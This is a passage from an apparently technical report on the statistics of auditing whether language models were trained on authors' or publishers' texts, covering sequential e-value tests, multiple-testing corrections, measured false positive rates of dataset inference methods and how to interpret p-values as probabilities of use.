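Adding passages has a similar effect. Suppose the arbiter tests a batch of passages, and whenever the p-value is above 0.05, adds another batch of the same size and tests everything again. If the corpus was not used in training and the passages are independent, the false positive rate is about 13% with up to five tests and about 17% with up to ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. An author's books contain too few passages for a false positive to become certain, but 17% is already more than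 three times the stated rate of 5%.

Unpublished audits are harder to deal with, because the reader doesn't know how many there were. If 40 groups each test a different unused corpus at the 5% level, on average two will get a false positive. If only those two publish, readers see two successful audits and no failures. A reader can at least multiply the published p-value by an estimated number of audits. With 40 audits, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.04, which is still some evidence, but 0.013 becomes 0.52.

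### Why a second model may not clear a false positive

Repeating a test on another model may not expose a false positive. Text that is unusually easy for one model to predict tends to be easy for the next, so if a corpus used to train neither model tests positive on the first, it may well test positive on the second.

Suppose the results for unused corpora follow a bell curve on each model, and a corpus's results on two models have a correlation of 0.9. Of the unused corpora that the test flags on the first model at the 0.05 level, it will also flag about 64% on the second. This falls to 24% with a correlation of 0.5 and 5% with no correlation. Multiplying the two false positive rates to get 0.25% would therefore seriously underestimate how often an unused corpus is flagged on both models when the results are correlated.

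Correlation between the twelve models' results lowers the chance of at least one false positive, from 46% to about 12% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. But an unused corpus that gets any false positives then gets five on average, instead of 1.3, and five positive results out of twelve would look like strong evidence that the corpus was used.

A real positive would probably also recur, since a developer that has collected a corpus may use it again. A change between releases could be more informative, because predictable prose should raise the scores on every release, not just from one release onwards. As with a control model, though, the arbiter would have to compare the change in a corpus's score with the changes for corpora known to be unused. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) formalises the problem of identifying when a given item entered the training data, for a developer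 that retrains on an accumulating dataset and releases a model at each step.

### E-values and Markov's inequality

An e-value is a non-negative number E, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair or worse odds. If the developer didn't use the corpus, the bet returns at most $1 on average, so a payout of $20 should be rare.

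Markov's inequality says how rare. Let I equal 1 when E is at least 1/α, and 0 otherwise. Then I ≤ αE in every case, because αE is at least 1 when I is 1, and is never negative. Taking averages of both sides gives

probability that E ≥ 1/α ≤ α × (average of E) ≤ α.

A test that flags a corpus when its e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%.

There are several ways to get an e-value. If the arbiter knows the distribution of the test statistic under the null hypothesis, the likelihood ratio of a specific alternative to the null is one. If the arbiter has calibration corpora and the results are positive numbers, another is

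E = (n + 1) × S / (S + S₁ + … + Sₙ)

where S is the suspect's result and S₁ to Sₙ are the calibration results. The n + 1 shares of the total add up to 1, and by exchangeability each has the same average, 1/(n + 1), so E averages exactly 1. It can't exceed n + 1, so with 99 calibration corpora the strongest possible evidence is 100.

An arbiter who has only a p-value can convert it to an e-value. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the formula E = 1/√p − 1 as an example. The conversion weakens the evidence considerably. The novelist's p-value of 0.013 becomes an e-value of 7.8, well short of 20, which would require a p-value of about 0.0023 or less.

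### Adding passages in batches

E-values are useful here because the arbiter can multiply them as evidence arrives. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, state that each new e-value must average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given all the earlier ones. The running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who reinvests everything in fair or unfavourable bets.

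By Ville's inequality, the chance that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 1/α, or when the bets run out. As in the earlier proof for Benjamini-Hochberg, no stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average, so the final amount averages at most $1 and is an e-value. Markov's inequality then gives the bound. The arbiter can therefore check the product after every batch, stop when it reaches 20, or continue next year, and the false positive rate stays at or below 5%.

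Suppose the arbiter tests the novelist's books in batches of 200 suspect and 200 comparison passages, and looks for the shift of 0.1 standard deviations used earlier. If passages are independent, the gap in one batch has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift is one standard error. If z is the observed gap in standard errors, the likelihood ratio is exp(z − ½), which averages 1 when the true gap is zero.

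| Batch | z | E-value of the batch | Running product | Ordinary p-value on all passages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 0.007 |

An arbiter watching the ordinary p-value would have stopped after the third batch and would have had no valid 5% guarantee. The product reaches 20 only after the fifth batch.

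This caution lowers power. If the developer did use the books, the product reaches 20 within five batches about 46% of the time. A single planned t-test on the same 1,000 passages in each set has a power of 72%, and the sequential test needs about 1,600 passages in each set to match that. Its false positive rate over five batches is only about 1.3%, because it keeps some of its error allowance for later batches and loses some whenever the product overshoots 20. Brannath and Fischer explain that a test can't use its full error allowance and still leave room to continue.

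The arbiter may choose each batch's test after seeing the earlier batches. For example, an aggregator could learn its weights from batches already tested and score only the next one, so the arbiter would not have to set aside passages solely for fitting.

The product of the batches' e-values is valid only if earlier batches don't predict later ones, but passages by one author usually do. In the earlier example, where passages by the same author have a correlation of 0.01, the results of two batches comparing one unused author with another have a correlation of about two thirds. Even if the arbiter widens the standard error so that each batch's e-value is valid on its own, the product will pass 20 for at least 27% of unused authors, given enough text. This happens because an author whose prose happens to be easy to predict gets an e-value above 1 in nearly every batch.

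### Combining results across models

The average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on each other, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A product of dependent e-values can have a mean far above 1, the limit for an e-value. If E is 0 or 2 with equal probability, multiplying it by an exact copy of itself gives 0 or 4, which averages 2. The product of twelve copies is 4,096 half the time. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that, under arbitrary dependence, no symmetric rule for combining e-values does essentially better than the plain average.

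A corpus tested on twelve models should therefore get the average of its twelve e-values. If one model gives 60 and the others give 1 each, the average is 5.9, which is below the threshold of 20, so the arbiter can't conclude that any of the twelve developers used the corpus. A single model would need an e-value of about 240 to bring the average to 20 by itself, which is as strict as a Bonferroni correction.

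If nobody knows how many models there will be, the arbiter can fix weights in advance that add up to at most 1, such as 1/[t(t + 1)] for model t, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The weighted sum of the e-values never decreases, and its final total averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Later models need more evidence, though. To bring the sum to 20 on its own, the first model would need an e-value of 40, and the twelfth would need an e-value of 3,120.

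Averaging also gives a worst case for unpublished audits, although the reader has to guess how many there were. If 39 other groups tested other corpora and published nothing, their e-values were at worst zero, so a published e-value of 1,000 still gives an average of at least 25 against the hypothesis that none of the 40 corpora was used.

### Many claimants at once

Wang and Ramdas adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. For m corpora and a false discovery rate of α, their e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the top k corpora. The proof is short. If the procedure flags R corpora, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m for every flagged corpus. Adding this up over the m₀ unused corpora and taking averages gives

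false discovery rate ≤ α × m₀/m.

This argument does not require the e-values to be independent. They can share a calibration set, or come from 30 suspect books from the same romance imprint, as long as each e-value is valid on its own. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the guarantee holds no matter when testing stops, so an association could end the screen when it chose. Distribution shift is still a problem, because a famous book that was not used in training may have an e-value that averages well above 1.

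The loss of power can be severe. If the ten authors' p-values from the earlier list are converted with Wang and Ramdas's formula, the largest e-value is 30.6, from a p-value of 0.001. At a level of 5%, e-BH needs one e-value of 200, two of 100 or five of 40, so it flags none of the ten, while ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg flagged five. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH is typically no more powerful than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg when the e-values come from converted p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes e-BH as conservative in practice, often with a false discovery rate far below its target, and tries to recover some of the lost power.

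### An open-ended stream of claimants

A collecting society might accept claims as authors come forward, and have to decide each one before knowing how many will follow. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a method called e-LOND for this. The society fixes weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1, and flags claimant t if

E ≥ 1/[α × γₜ × (number flagged so far + 1)].

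The false discovery rate is then at most α after every claim, whatever the dependence between the tests. Once a claimant is flagged, the list of flagged claimants has at least the length in the brackets. By the same reasoning as before, a claimant t whose corpus was not used in training therefore contributes at most α × γₜ to the rate.

With a level of 10% and the weights 1/[t(t + 1)], the first claimant needs an e-value of 20. The tenth needs 1,100 if the society has flagged nobody, but 220 if it has flagged four. The hundredth needs 101,000 after no flags and 5,050 after nineteen. Authors with equally strong evidence face very different standards depending on when they apply, which may be hard to defend to the later ones. Weights that fall more slowly would reduce this difference, but early claimants would then need stronger evidence.

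In Xu and Ramdas's simulations, e-LOND made more true discoveries than the comparable methods for p-values with unknown dependence. But it had the lowest power of the four methods compared on a drug-screening task with a shared calibration set, where the evidence came from weighted rank p-values. Only a version of e-LOND with randomly drawn cut-offs overtook the other methods on that task. An audit based on rank p-values would resemble the drug-screening task more than the simulations.

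### Audits that have used sequential tests

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) ran a sequential audit of training data using planted marks. The data owner makes two versions of every item, flips a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other private. Later the owner goes through the pairs one at a time, in random order, and checks whether the model's membership score is higher for the published version. If the developer didn't use the data, this should happen in about half the pairs.

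After every pair, the owner updates a confidence interval for the total number of pairs that favour the published version. The chance that any of these intervals misses the true total is at most 2.5%. The owner stops and reports a detection when the lower end of the interval reaches a set threshold. A model not trained on the published version would exceed this threshold with at most 2.5% probability, so the two limits add up to the stated 5%. For 1,000 pairs, the lowest threshold the theorem permits is 562, which coin flips would reach only about once in 20,000 tries, so the test loses some power here too.

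Huang, Gong and Reiter fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, an open language model, on 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 were marked. With one pass of training, the test detected the marks in all 20 runs on each of three datasets after checking roughly 290 to 390 pairs. With three passes, it needed about 12 pairs. The test detected nothing in 60 runs on the original Llama 2, which had presumably not seen the marked sentences. If the runs were independent, a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce no detections in 60 runs about one time in twenty.

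They lacked the computing power to test pre-training, though they expect the method to work there. That seems optimistic when the data owner is a single author. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) notes that the method assumes an owner can mark 1% to 10% of the training data. The paper reports retests on image classifiers with much less marked data and concludes that such cases remain a major challenge. One novel is roughly a ten-millionth of a trillion-token training set. Developers may also try to defeat such audits, and Huang's dissertation, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (2026), includes a method for doing so by cleaning the training data.

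The framework doesn't correct for repeated audits either. In an experiment with image classifiers, up to ten owners each ran a test at a 5% false positive rate. All of them had contributed data, so every detection was correct. But if the developer had used none of their data, ten owners running independent tests would have up to a 40% chance of at least one false accusation. An owner who tests a second model reuses the same coin flips. If the published versions happen to be easier to predict, they will probably be easier for both models, so the owner should average the evidence rather than multiply it.

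Sequential tests have spread faster in neighbouring fields. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether an algorithm satisfies differential privacy, a formal limit on what its output reveals about any one record. The test cut the number of samples needed from 50,000 to a few hundred. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (Luo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to detect text generated by a watermarked model, not to determine what the model was trained on.

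No published study appears to have tried e-values, e-BH or online control in dataset inference on books already in print. Even the November 2026 framework of Niu and colleagues uses fixed-sample p-values and ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg. Nobody has measured how strongly successive batches from one author depend on each other, or how strongly an unused corpus's results agree across successive commercial models. Until someone does, multiplying e-values from batches or models is unsafe for such books, and averaging them may leave too little power to detect anything.

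## What error rates published audits have achieved

To measure a test's achieved false positive rate, researchers have to run the full test on corpora known to be unused. Most published audits include few of these null trials, and many of those trials reuse the same text across several models.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a test has a true false positive rate of f. The chance that it flags nothing in n independent null trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, so

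upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test produces no false positives in 20 trials on unused corpora, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is 13.9%. A test with that rate would produce no false positives in 20 such trials 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 trials without a false positive, lowering it to 5% takes 59, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If some trials do produce false positives, the limit is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. One false positive in 20 trials gives a limit of 21.6%.

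Maini and colleagues ran 20 null trials, one for each part of the Pile. In each trial, they split that part's validation text, which the Pythia developers had held out of training, into two subsets and tested one against the other. None of the 20 combined p-values fell below their threshold of 0.1. The upper limit on the false positive rate is 13.9%, which is above that threshold, so the trials do not show that the test meets its nominal rate of 10%. A test with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce no false positives in 20 trials about 12% of the time.

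The null trials were also smaller than the trials on training text. Each validation subset had 500 examples, compared with 1,000 from each side in the trials on training text, and the regression was fitted to half the usual amount of data. If the test has a flaw that produces false positives, smaller trials are less likely to reveal it. For example, a spurious gap of 0.1 standard deviations would trigger a single t-test with a p-value threshold of 0.1 62% of the time with 500 passages on each side, and 83% of the time with 1,000.

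A bigger limitation of the 20 trials is that they compared random subsets of one validation set, which don't differ systematically in date, editing or fame. The trials can reveal overfitting or a faulty formula, but not how often the test would flag an unused novel when it is compared with drafts. The rule for combining ten seeds also made it likely that the trials would produce no false positives, because it is much stricter than the threshold suggests.

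The detection results are stronger. The test flagged the training text of all 20 parts, so by the same formula its power on text like the Pile is at least 86.1%, with 95% confidence.

### A false positive that the original null trials missed

An earlier version of dataset inference shows how a badly chosen null trial can mislead. In 2021, Maini and other colleagues proposed a test of whether a suspect image classifier was derived from a victim's private data. The test measures how much noise can be added to an image before the classifier's prediction changes. A regression then uses these measurements to distinguish the victim's private images from public ones.

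In the original evaluation, the innocent model was trained on the same public images that the regression used as examples of public data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, tested a more realistic innocent model. They randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two halves, then trained the victim's model on one half and the innocent model on the other.

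The test wrongly flagged the independent model as stolen. With only ten private images, the model's p-value averaged about 10⁻⁸ over five runs on CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The innocent model from the original set-up averaged 0.46 on CIFAR-10. The evidence against the independent model became stronger when Szyller and colleagues used more private images, up to 100. Neither a larger regression network nor more data for fitting it removed the false positives.

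The independent model had not trained on the private or the public images in the comparison, so the gap can't have come from memorising them. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data, such as those of two firms that buy from the same vendor, respond to images in similar ways. These results don't carry over directly to language models, where the scores and the comparison are different, but they show that a null trial should resemble a case in which an innocent party is likely to be accused.

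### The 2026 retest

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* describes the broadest retest so far. It covers 25 models whose training data the researchers knew or could largely infer from documentation, and several commercial model families whose training data are secret. The researchers tried dataset inference, post-hoc dataset inference (which generates its own comparison text) and CoDeC.

CoDeC measures how often a model becomes less confident about a text when another text from the same dataset comes before it. The added text usually helps the model if the dataset is unfamiliar, but may not if the model has memorised the dataset. CoDeC counts the dataset as used for training if confidence falls for more than 80% of the texts, but it doesn't give a p-value.

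The methods were correct in 201 of the 335 outcomes with a known answer, or 60%. Dataset inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, post-hoc inference in 25 of 47 and CoDeC in 71 of 144. These totals combine used and unused text, so a method that never flagged anything could score well on a set that was mostly unused. The errors on unused text are more informative for someone who might face an accusation.

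Dataset inference failed most clearly when it was tested on OLMo 2 with benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions. A benchmark usually has two parts, called splits, one for training and one for testing. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on the training split of GSM8K (school maths), but not on the GSM8K test split or on either split of MMLU (general knowledge) or DROP (reading comprehension). Testing three model sizes on these five unused splits gave 15 chances for a false positive.

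Dataset inference wrongly flagged 6 of the 15, the training splits of MMLU and DROP at all three sizes. It also correctly flagged the GSM8K training split every time. A benchmark's training split can differ from its test split in difficulty, style or construction, even though the test split seems a natural comparison set. The researchers suggest that dataset inference detected such differences. The results for the three training splits alone would not distinguish the one correct accusation from the two wrong ones.

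The retest covered 11 models from PLLuM, a family of Polish models. For all 11, dataset inference again flagged the training split of PLLuM's alignment data, with p-values of 0.00. The counts of correct outcomes imply that only three of the models had trained on it. The five base models certainly hadn't, because developers add alignment data at a later stage. Since the test flagged every model, its three correct results are no evidence that it can detect training.

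On seven medical models, dataset inference flagged none of the 14 unused test splits but only 4 of the 14 training splits. It missed the training split of MedQA, a set of exam questions, for every model.

Across all tasks, dataset inference flagged 14 of the 96 cases where the text was unused (15%, against a nominal 10%) and 23 of the 48 where it was used. All 14 false positives came from three pieces of text, so the rate could have been very different with other benchmarks.

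In the main experiments on post-hoc inference, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on samples of about 2,000 texts, the size of a typical benchmark, and used it to imitate the endings of the suspect texts. The imitations were poor. A classifier that saw only the text could tell them from the real endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90.

On four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, the method flagged 4 of the 16 cases in which the text was not used in training and none of the 16 in which it was. All four false positives were on Hacker News posts, with p-values of 0.049, 0.007, 0.006 and 0.009. The p-values for Hacker News posts that were used in training ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, so the test found stronger evidence of training use for the unused posts than for the used ones.

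The researchers then repeated the test with generated text released by the method's inventors. The generator had been trained on nearly all of each part. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The method flagged none of the 16 unused cases but still missed 9 of the 16 used ones, including all eight from Common Crawl and Stack Exchange. A publisher with a large archive might be able to train a good enough generator, but a single novelist has far less text than the smallest of these collections.

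CoDeC did worst on the Pile, where it flagged all 16 used cases and all 16 unused ones. Its results depend on whether a model has learned a kind of text, and held-out Hacker News posts are the same kind of text as the posts in the training data. An author's unused book would presumably be wrongly flagged for the same reason if the developer had trained on her other books.

### Why four model sizes are not four trials

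The four false positives on Hacker News amount to one failure, because the suspect posts and generated endings were the same for every size of Pythia, and all four models were trained on the same data. The text-only classifier was also identical in all four trials, since it never queries the model. If the generated posts are unrealistic in a way that affects one model's scores, they will probably affect the other three models' scores too.

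The same caution applies to the 16 clean outcomes with the better generator, because they come from only four pieces of text. Treating them as 16 independent trials gives an upper limit of 17.1% on the error rate, while treating them as four gives 52.7%. The appropriate limit lies between these figures, probably close to the higher one. If the outcomes for different sizes had a correlation of 0.9, the 16 would carry about as much information as 4.3 independent trials, by the same design effect as for passages from one author.

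Dataset inference flagged 3 of the 17 unused splits in the retest, counting each text once. The upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is therefore about 40%, and even that assumes that splits of the same benchmark are independent. To lower the limit much, an audit would need more unused corpora rather than more model sizes.

The researchers also tested Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, whose training data are secret. Dataset inference flagged the GSM8K training split for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma, and they infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma on it. This inference is weak, because elsewhere in the study the test missed more than half of the cases in which a model had been trained on the dataset. A flag on MMLU or DROP would be even weaker evidence of training, because the test flagged both for OLMo 2, whose developers hadn't used them.

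### Tests that need only a chatbot's replies

Commercial developers often hide token probabilities, so some researchers have built tests that use only the text a model returns.

**Comparison with reference models.** *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model was trained on a set of instructions with written answers. Counting how often the model reproduces those answers would be misleading, because a model can produce near copies of answers it never trained on. GPT-3.5 did so for 620 of 9,157 instructions from one dataset. Fine-tuning it on that dataset raised the number to 1,490. For questions that asked the model to find information in a given passage, the number rose only from 263 to 290.

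Their test therefore uses five open reference models, each in one version that has trained on the dataset and one that hasn't.

1. The arbiter keeps only the instructions for which training moved all five models' replies much closer to the dataset's own answer.
2. The arbiter puts these instructions to the suspect model. An instruction counts as positive if the suspect's reply is clearly closer to the trained version of every reference model than to the untrained version.
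3. If more instructions are positive than negative, the arbiter concludes that the developer used the dataset.

The test decides by majority vote, so it has no p-value or nominal false positive rate. Zhou and colleagues measured its false positive rate on four instruction datasets, using 20 models per dataset that had no record of training on it. The test flagged none of these 80 models, while an older black-box method that they adapted for comparison flagged 41. The new test also detected all 80 models that had trained on the datasets.

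In a harder trial, Zhou and colleagues tested models that had trained on text similar to the suspect corpus. They split each dataset in half, treated one half as the suspect corpus and fine-tuned 25 models on the other. The test wrongly flagged 5 of the 100 models, two on one dataset and three on OpenHermes. All three OpenHermes errors were among the 20 models whose architecture differed from that of the reference models, so the true error rate for such models could be as high as 34.4%. Adding more reference models later corrected three of the five errors. But Zhou and colleagues made this change after seeing the errors and checked it on the same models, so the improved version still needs a fresh trial.

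These trials vary the model much more than the text, so they estimate how often the test would flag different models as trained on one of four datasets. An association that checks one model for the work of 500 authors needs the error rate for new authors, and four datasets provide little evidence about that. The datasets were also used for fine-tuning, usually over several passes, which leaves a much stronger trace than one pass over a novel in pre-training.

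**CatShift**, from *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tunes the suspect model itself. Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so an arbiter can do this without seeing the weights. The arbiter fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect text and compares its continuations of the remaining passages before and after. According to the paper, the continuations change more if the developer had already trained on the text. The arbiter does the same with text known not to be in the training data, then compares the two sets of changes with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions. Like the energy test, it responds to a difference in either direction.

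Xiong and colleagues ran CatShift on 22 parts of the Pile, using validation text as the non-members. At a threshold of 0.1, it produced no false positives on the smallest Pythia model they tested or on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and one on each of two smaller GPT-Neo models. It missed 7 of the 22 training sets on the Pythia model.

The headline result for the same model is much better, with a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, but it requires choosing the cut-off after seeing the results for all the known sets. An arbiter who followed the stated rule would have had a true positive rate of 68%.

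Xiong and colleagues report that false positives were most common on the part of the Pile that comes from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. They suggest that the regular style and structure of literary works can make unused books look like training data. Only one of the Pile's 22 very different kinds of text is made up of such books, so the overall false positive rate can easily hide a much higher rate for fiction, which is worrying for novelists.

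### Audits of real books and publishers

**O'Reilly Media.** The best-known audit of a publisher is *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books. Tim O'Reilly, the firm's founder, explains in a post for the firm that reports about Meta's use of pirated books made him wonder whether OpenAI had done the same. The publisher was therefore not chosen at random, though the suspicion arose independently of the test.

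The method, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model has to pick a book's real paragraph from among paraphrases of it. A model that picks correctly unusually often may have trained on the book. The non-members were O'Reilly books published after the model's training cutoff. For GPT-4o, the test had an AUC of 82% on paragraphs from behind the publisher's paywall and 64% on publicly available ones, according to eWeek's *AI Controversy*.

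An AUC of 82% has to be converted into error rates. If scores for books used in training and for other books follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to detecting 36% of the training books at a false positive rate of 5%, or 15% at a rate of 1%. eWeek incorrectly describes the 82% as the likelihood that OpenAI trained on the books.

The AUC is also uncertain because there are so few books. Even if the 34 books were split evenly between older and newer ones, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 96%. Rosenblat and colleagues call the sample small.

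The date problem returns with newer books, because a model may choose the real paragraph more easily when the technology in it is familiar, whether or not it trained on the book. GPT-4o Mini showed no recognition of the same publisher's books, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it is a much smaller model and may be less sensitive to familiar material. A better control would be another technical publisher whose older books OpenAI is known not to have used. The study lacks this control, so it has no null trial for a publisher.

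*Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed published results for single books. The study tested OpenLLaMA, whose training data are public. The members were 1,000 books from a Project Gutenberg collection in the training data. The non-members were 1,000 books that volunteers added to Project Gutenberg after that collection ended in February 2019. Both sets included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, to limit differences in language.

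"Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" adjusted a language model's probability for each token by how common the token is, and summarised each document as a histogram of the adjusted values. It then trained a classifier to predict from these histograms whether a document was in the model's training data. On books the classifier had not been fitted on, its average AUC was 0.856. It detected 64.4% of the books used in training at a false positive rate of 10%, and 18.75% at a rate of 1%. For academic papers, it detected 19.5% and 5.9% at the same two rates.

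The researchers took these false positive rates from a curve they drew using the test books themselves, without fixing a threshold beforehand. Each test set had 200 unused books, so a rate of 1% means two false positives. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, two false positives in 200 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3.1%.

The classifier may also be picking up differences between the books that have nothing to do with training. Volunteers probably digitised the more popular books first, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that such books are more likely to appear elsewhere on the web. Three of their results fit this explanation:

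- Simple scores, such as average loss, separated the books barely better than chance.
- Without the adjustment for common tokens, the best AUC was only 0.57. The adjustment adds information about the book's vocabulary, which a classifier could use without any trace of training.
- The AUC was almost the same for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, although memorisation usually grows with size.

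The classifier may still have detected training, but if a text-only classifier also reached an AUC near 0.86, that would explain the whole result.

Meeus and colleagues tested each book separately and did not correct for testing many. If their test were applied to 1,000 books, 50 of which the developer had used for training, half of the books flagged would be false positives at a false positive rate of 1%, and three quarters would be at 10%.

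Xiong and colleagues also tried CatShift on GPT-3.5, using a benchmark of books labelled as members or non-members of OpenAI's training data. The p-value was 0.00006 for the member books and 0.711 for the non-members. Each group produced only one p-value, so this apparently clear separation includes just one null trial.

### The results side by side

The table counts each unused text once, even if the researchers tested it on several models. For the black-box method, it counts models instead. Each "case" in the last column is one text paired with one model.

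| Test | Model | Unit tested | Threshold | False positives in null trials | Upper 95% limit | Used text detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, original study | Pythia 12B | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 20 of 20 |
| Dataset inference, retest | Pythia, 4 sizes | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 53% | 12 of 16 cases |
| Dataset inference, retest | OLMo 2, 3 sizes | Benchmark split | 0.1 | 2 of 5 | 81% | 3 of 3 cases |
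| Dataset inference, retest | 7 medical models | Benchmark split | 0.1 | 0 of 2 | 78% | 4 of 14 cases |
| Dataset inference, retest | 11 Polish models | Split of fine-tuning data | 0.1 | 1 of 6 | 58% | 4 of 15 cases |
| Post-hoc inference, small generator | Pythia, 4 sizes | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0 of 16 cases |
| Post-hoc inference, full generator | Pythia, 4 sizes | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 53% | 7 of 16 cases |
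| Black-box method, unrelated models | Various | Instruction dataset | Majority vote | 0 of 80 models | 3.7% | 80 of 80 models |
| Black-box method, models trained on similar text | Various | Half an instruction dataset | Majority vote | 5 of 100 models | 10.2% | Not tested |
| CatShift | Pythia 410M | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 0 of 22 | 12.7% | 15 of 22 |
| CatShift | GPT-Neo 125M | Part of the Pile | 0.1 | 1 of 22 | 19.8% | At least 19 of 22 |
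| CatShift | GPT-3.5 | Group of books | 0.1 | 0 of 1 | 95% | 1 of 1 |
| Histogram classifier | OpenLLaMA 7B | Book | Chosen on the test books | 2 of 200 | 3.1% | 18.75% |

The lowest limits on error rates are for tests on single books and on fine-tuned instruction datasets. No test in the table uses an author's or a publisher's works as its unit. The parts of the Pile are the closest in size to such a collection, but each part mixes the work of many writers, so its passages vary more than one novelist's.

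### Rates for a whole author or publisher

No published study appears to have measured a false positive rate for whole authors or whole publishers. The closest is an experiment on one blogger's posts that had not been used for training, which ordinary dataset inference wrongly flagged. The O'Reilly study tested one publisher whose books were suspected of being in the training data, with no control publisher. Liu et al. and Niu et al. measured error rates for single texts and randomly assembled collections, which lack the shared style of an author's books or a publisher's list.

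Neither computing time nor expense explains the gap. If 59 null trials give no false positives, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 5%. In the 2026 retest, one run of dataset inference took about 12 minutes on average, so 59 runs would take about 12 hours. CatShift is more expensive on a commercial model, at an estimated $156 or so per dataset on GPT-3.5 (Xiong and colleagues), but the total for 59 datasets would be roughly $9,200, which is still small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

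Finding suitable authors is harder, but open models make it possible. Meeus and colleagues found 9,542 English books added to Project Gutenberg after the cutoff date of the collection in OpenLLaMA's training data. Researchers could group these books by author, check the public training data for other copies, and exclude every author with a book in it. They could then run the full test once for each remaining author, using some of the author's books as the suspect set and others as the comparison set. This would give a first false positive rate for whole authors, though most of them would be long dead and not very famous. It would not show how differences between drafts and finished books affect the rate, because Project Gutenberg has only finished books.

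## Reporting a p-value that withstands challenge

A p-value doesn't measure how likely it is that the developer used the corpus, which is what most people who read an audit want to know. An auditor who presents it as that probability gives the developer an easy way to discredit the whole finding.

### From a p-value to a probability

To get from a test result to a probability of use, the reader needs a prior probability, which is how likely use seemed before the test. Bayes' rule then gives

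odds of use after a flag = odds before the test × (power / false positive rate)

In the earlier screen of 1,000 authors, the prior was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. With a power of 40% and a threshold of 0.05, the ratio in brackets is 8. The odds after a flag are therefore 8 to 19, so the probability that the developer used a flagged author's work is about 30%. At a threshold of 0.001 and the same power, the ratio is 400 and the probability is about 95%.

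Keeping the same power at a stricter threshold requires a much better test. If the association lowers the threshold on its existing test to 0.001, power falls from 40% to about 4.5%, and the probability that a flagged corpus was used in training is about 70%.

The 30% is also an average over all the flagged authors. If an author's p-value is exactly 0.05, the probability that their corpus was used in training is only about 16%.

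Reading the p-value as the probability of innocence is the prosecutor's fallacy. The novelist's p-value in the opening example was 0.013, from a gap of 2.24 standard errors. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, that gap is at most 12 times as likely under training as under innocence. If the prior probability of training was 5%, the probability of innocence is therefore at least 61%. If the prior was 50%, it is at least 8%. Both are well above the 1.3% obtained by misreading the p-value.

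*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses the same ratio to argue that its watermark test, SIGIL, would suit a court. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10% injection rate, the test detected 73.4% of the models trained on marked data at a false positive rate of 1%. That gives a ratio of 73.4, which the paper compares with 10, a threshold that forensic statisticians commonly cite for strong evidence. But with a prior of 5%, about one flag in five would still be wrong. The ratio would also be lower if the test had less power, as it presumably would for a single book in a huge training set.

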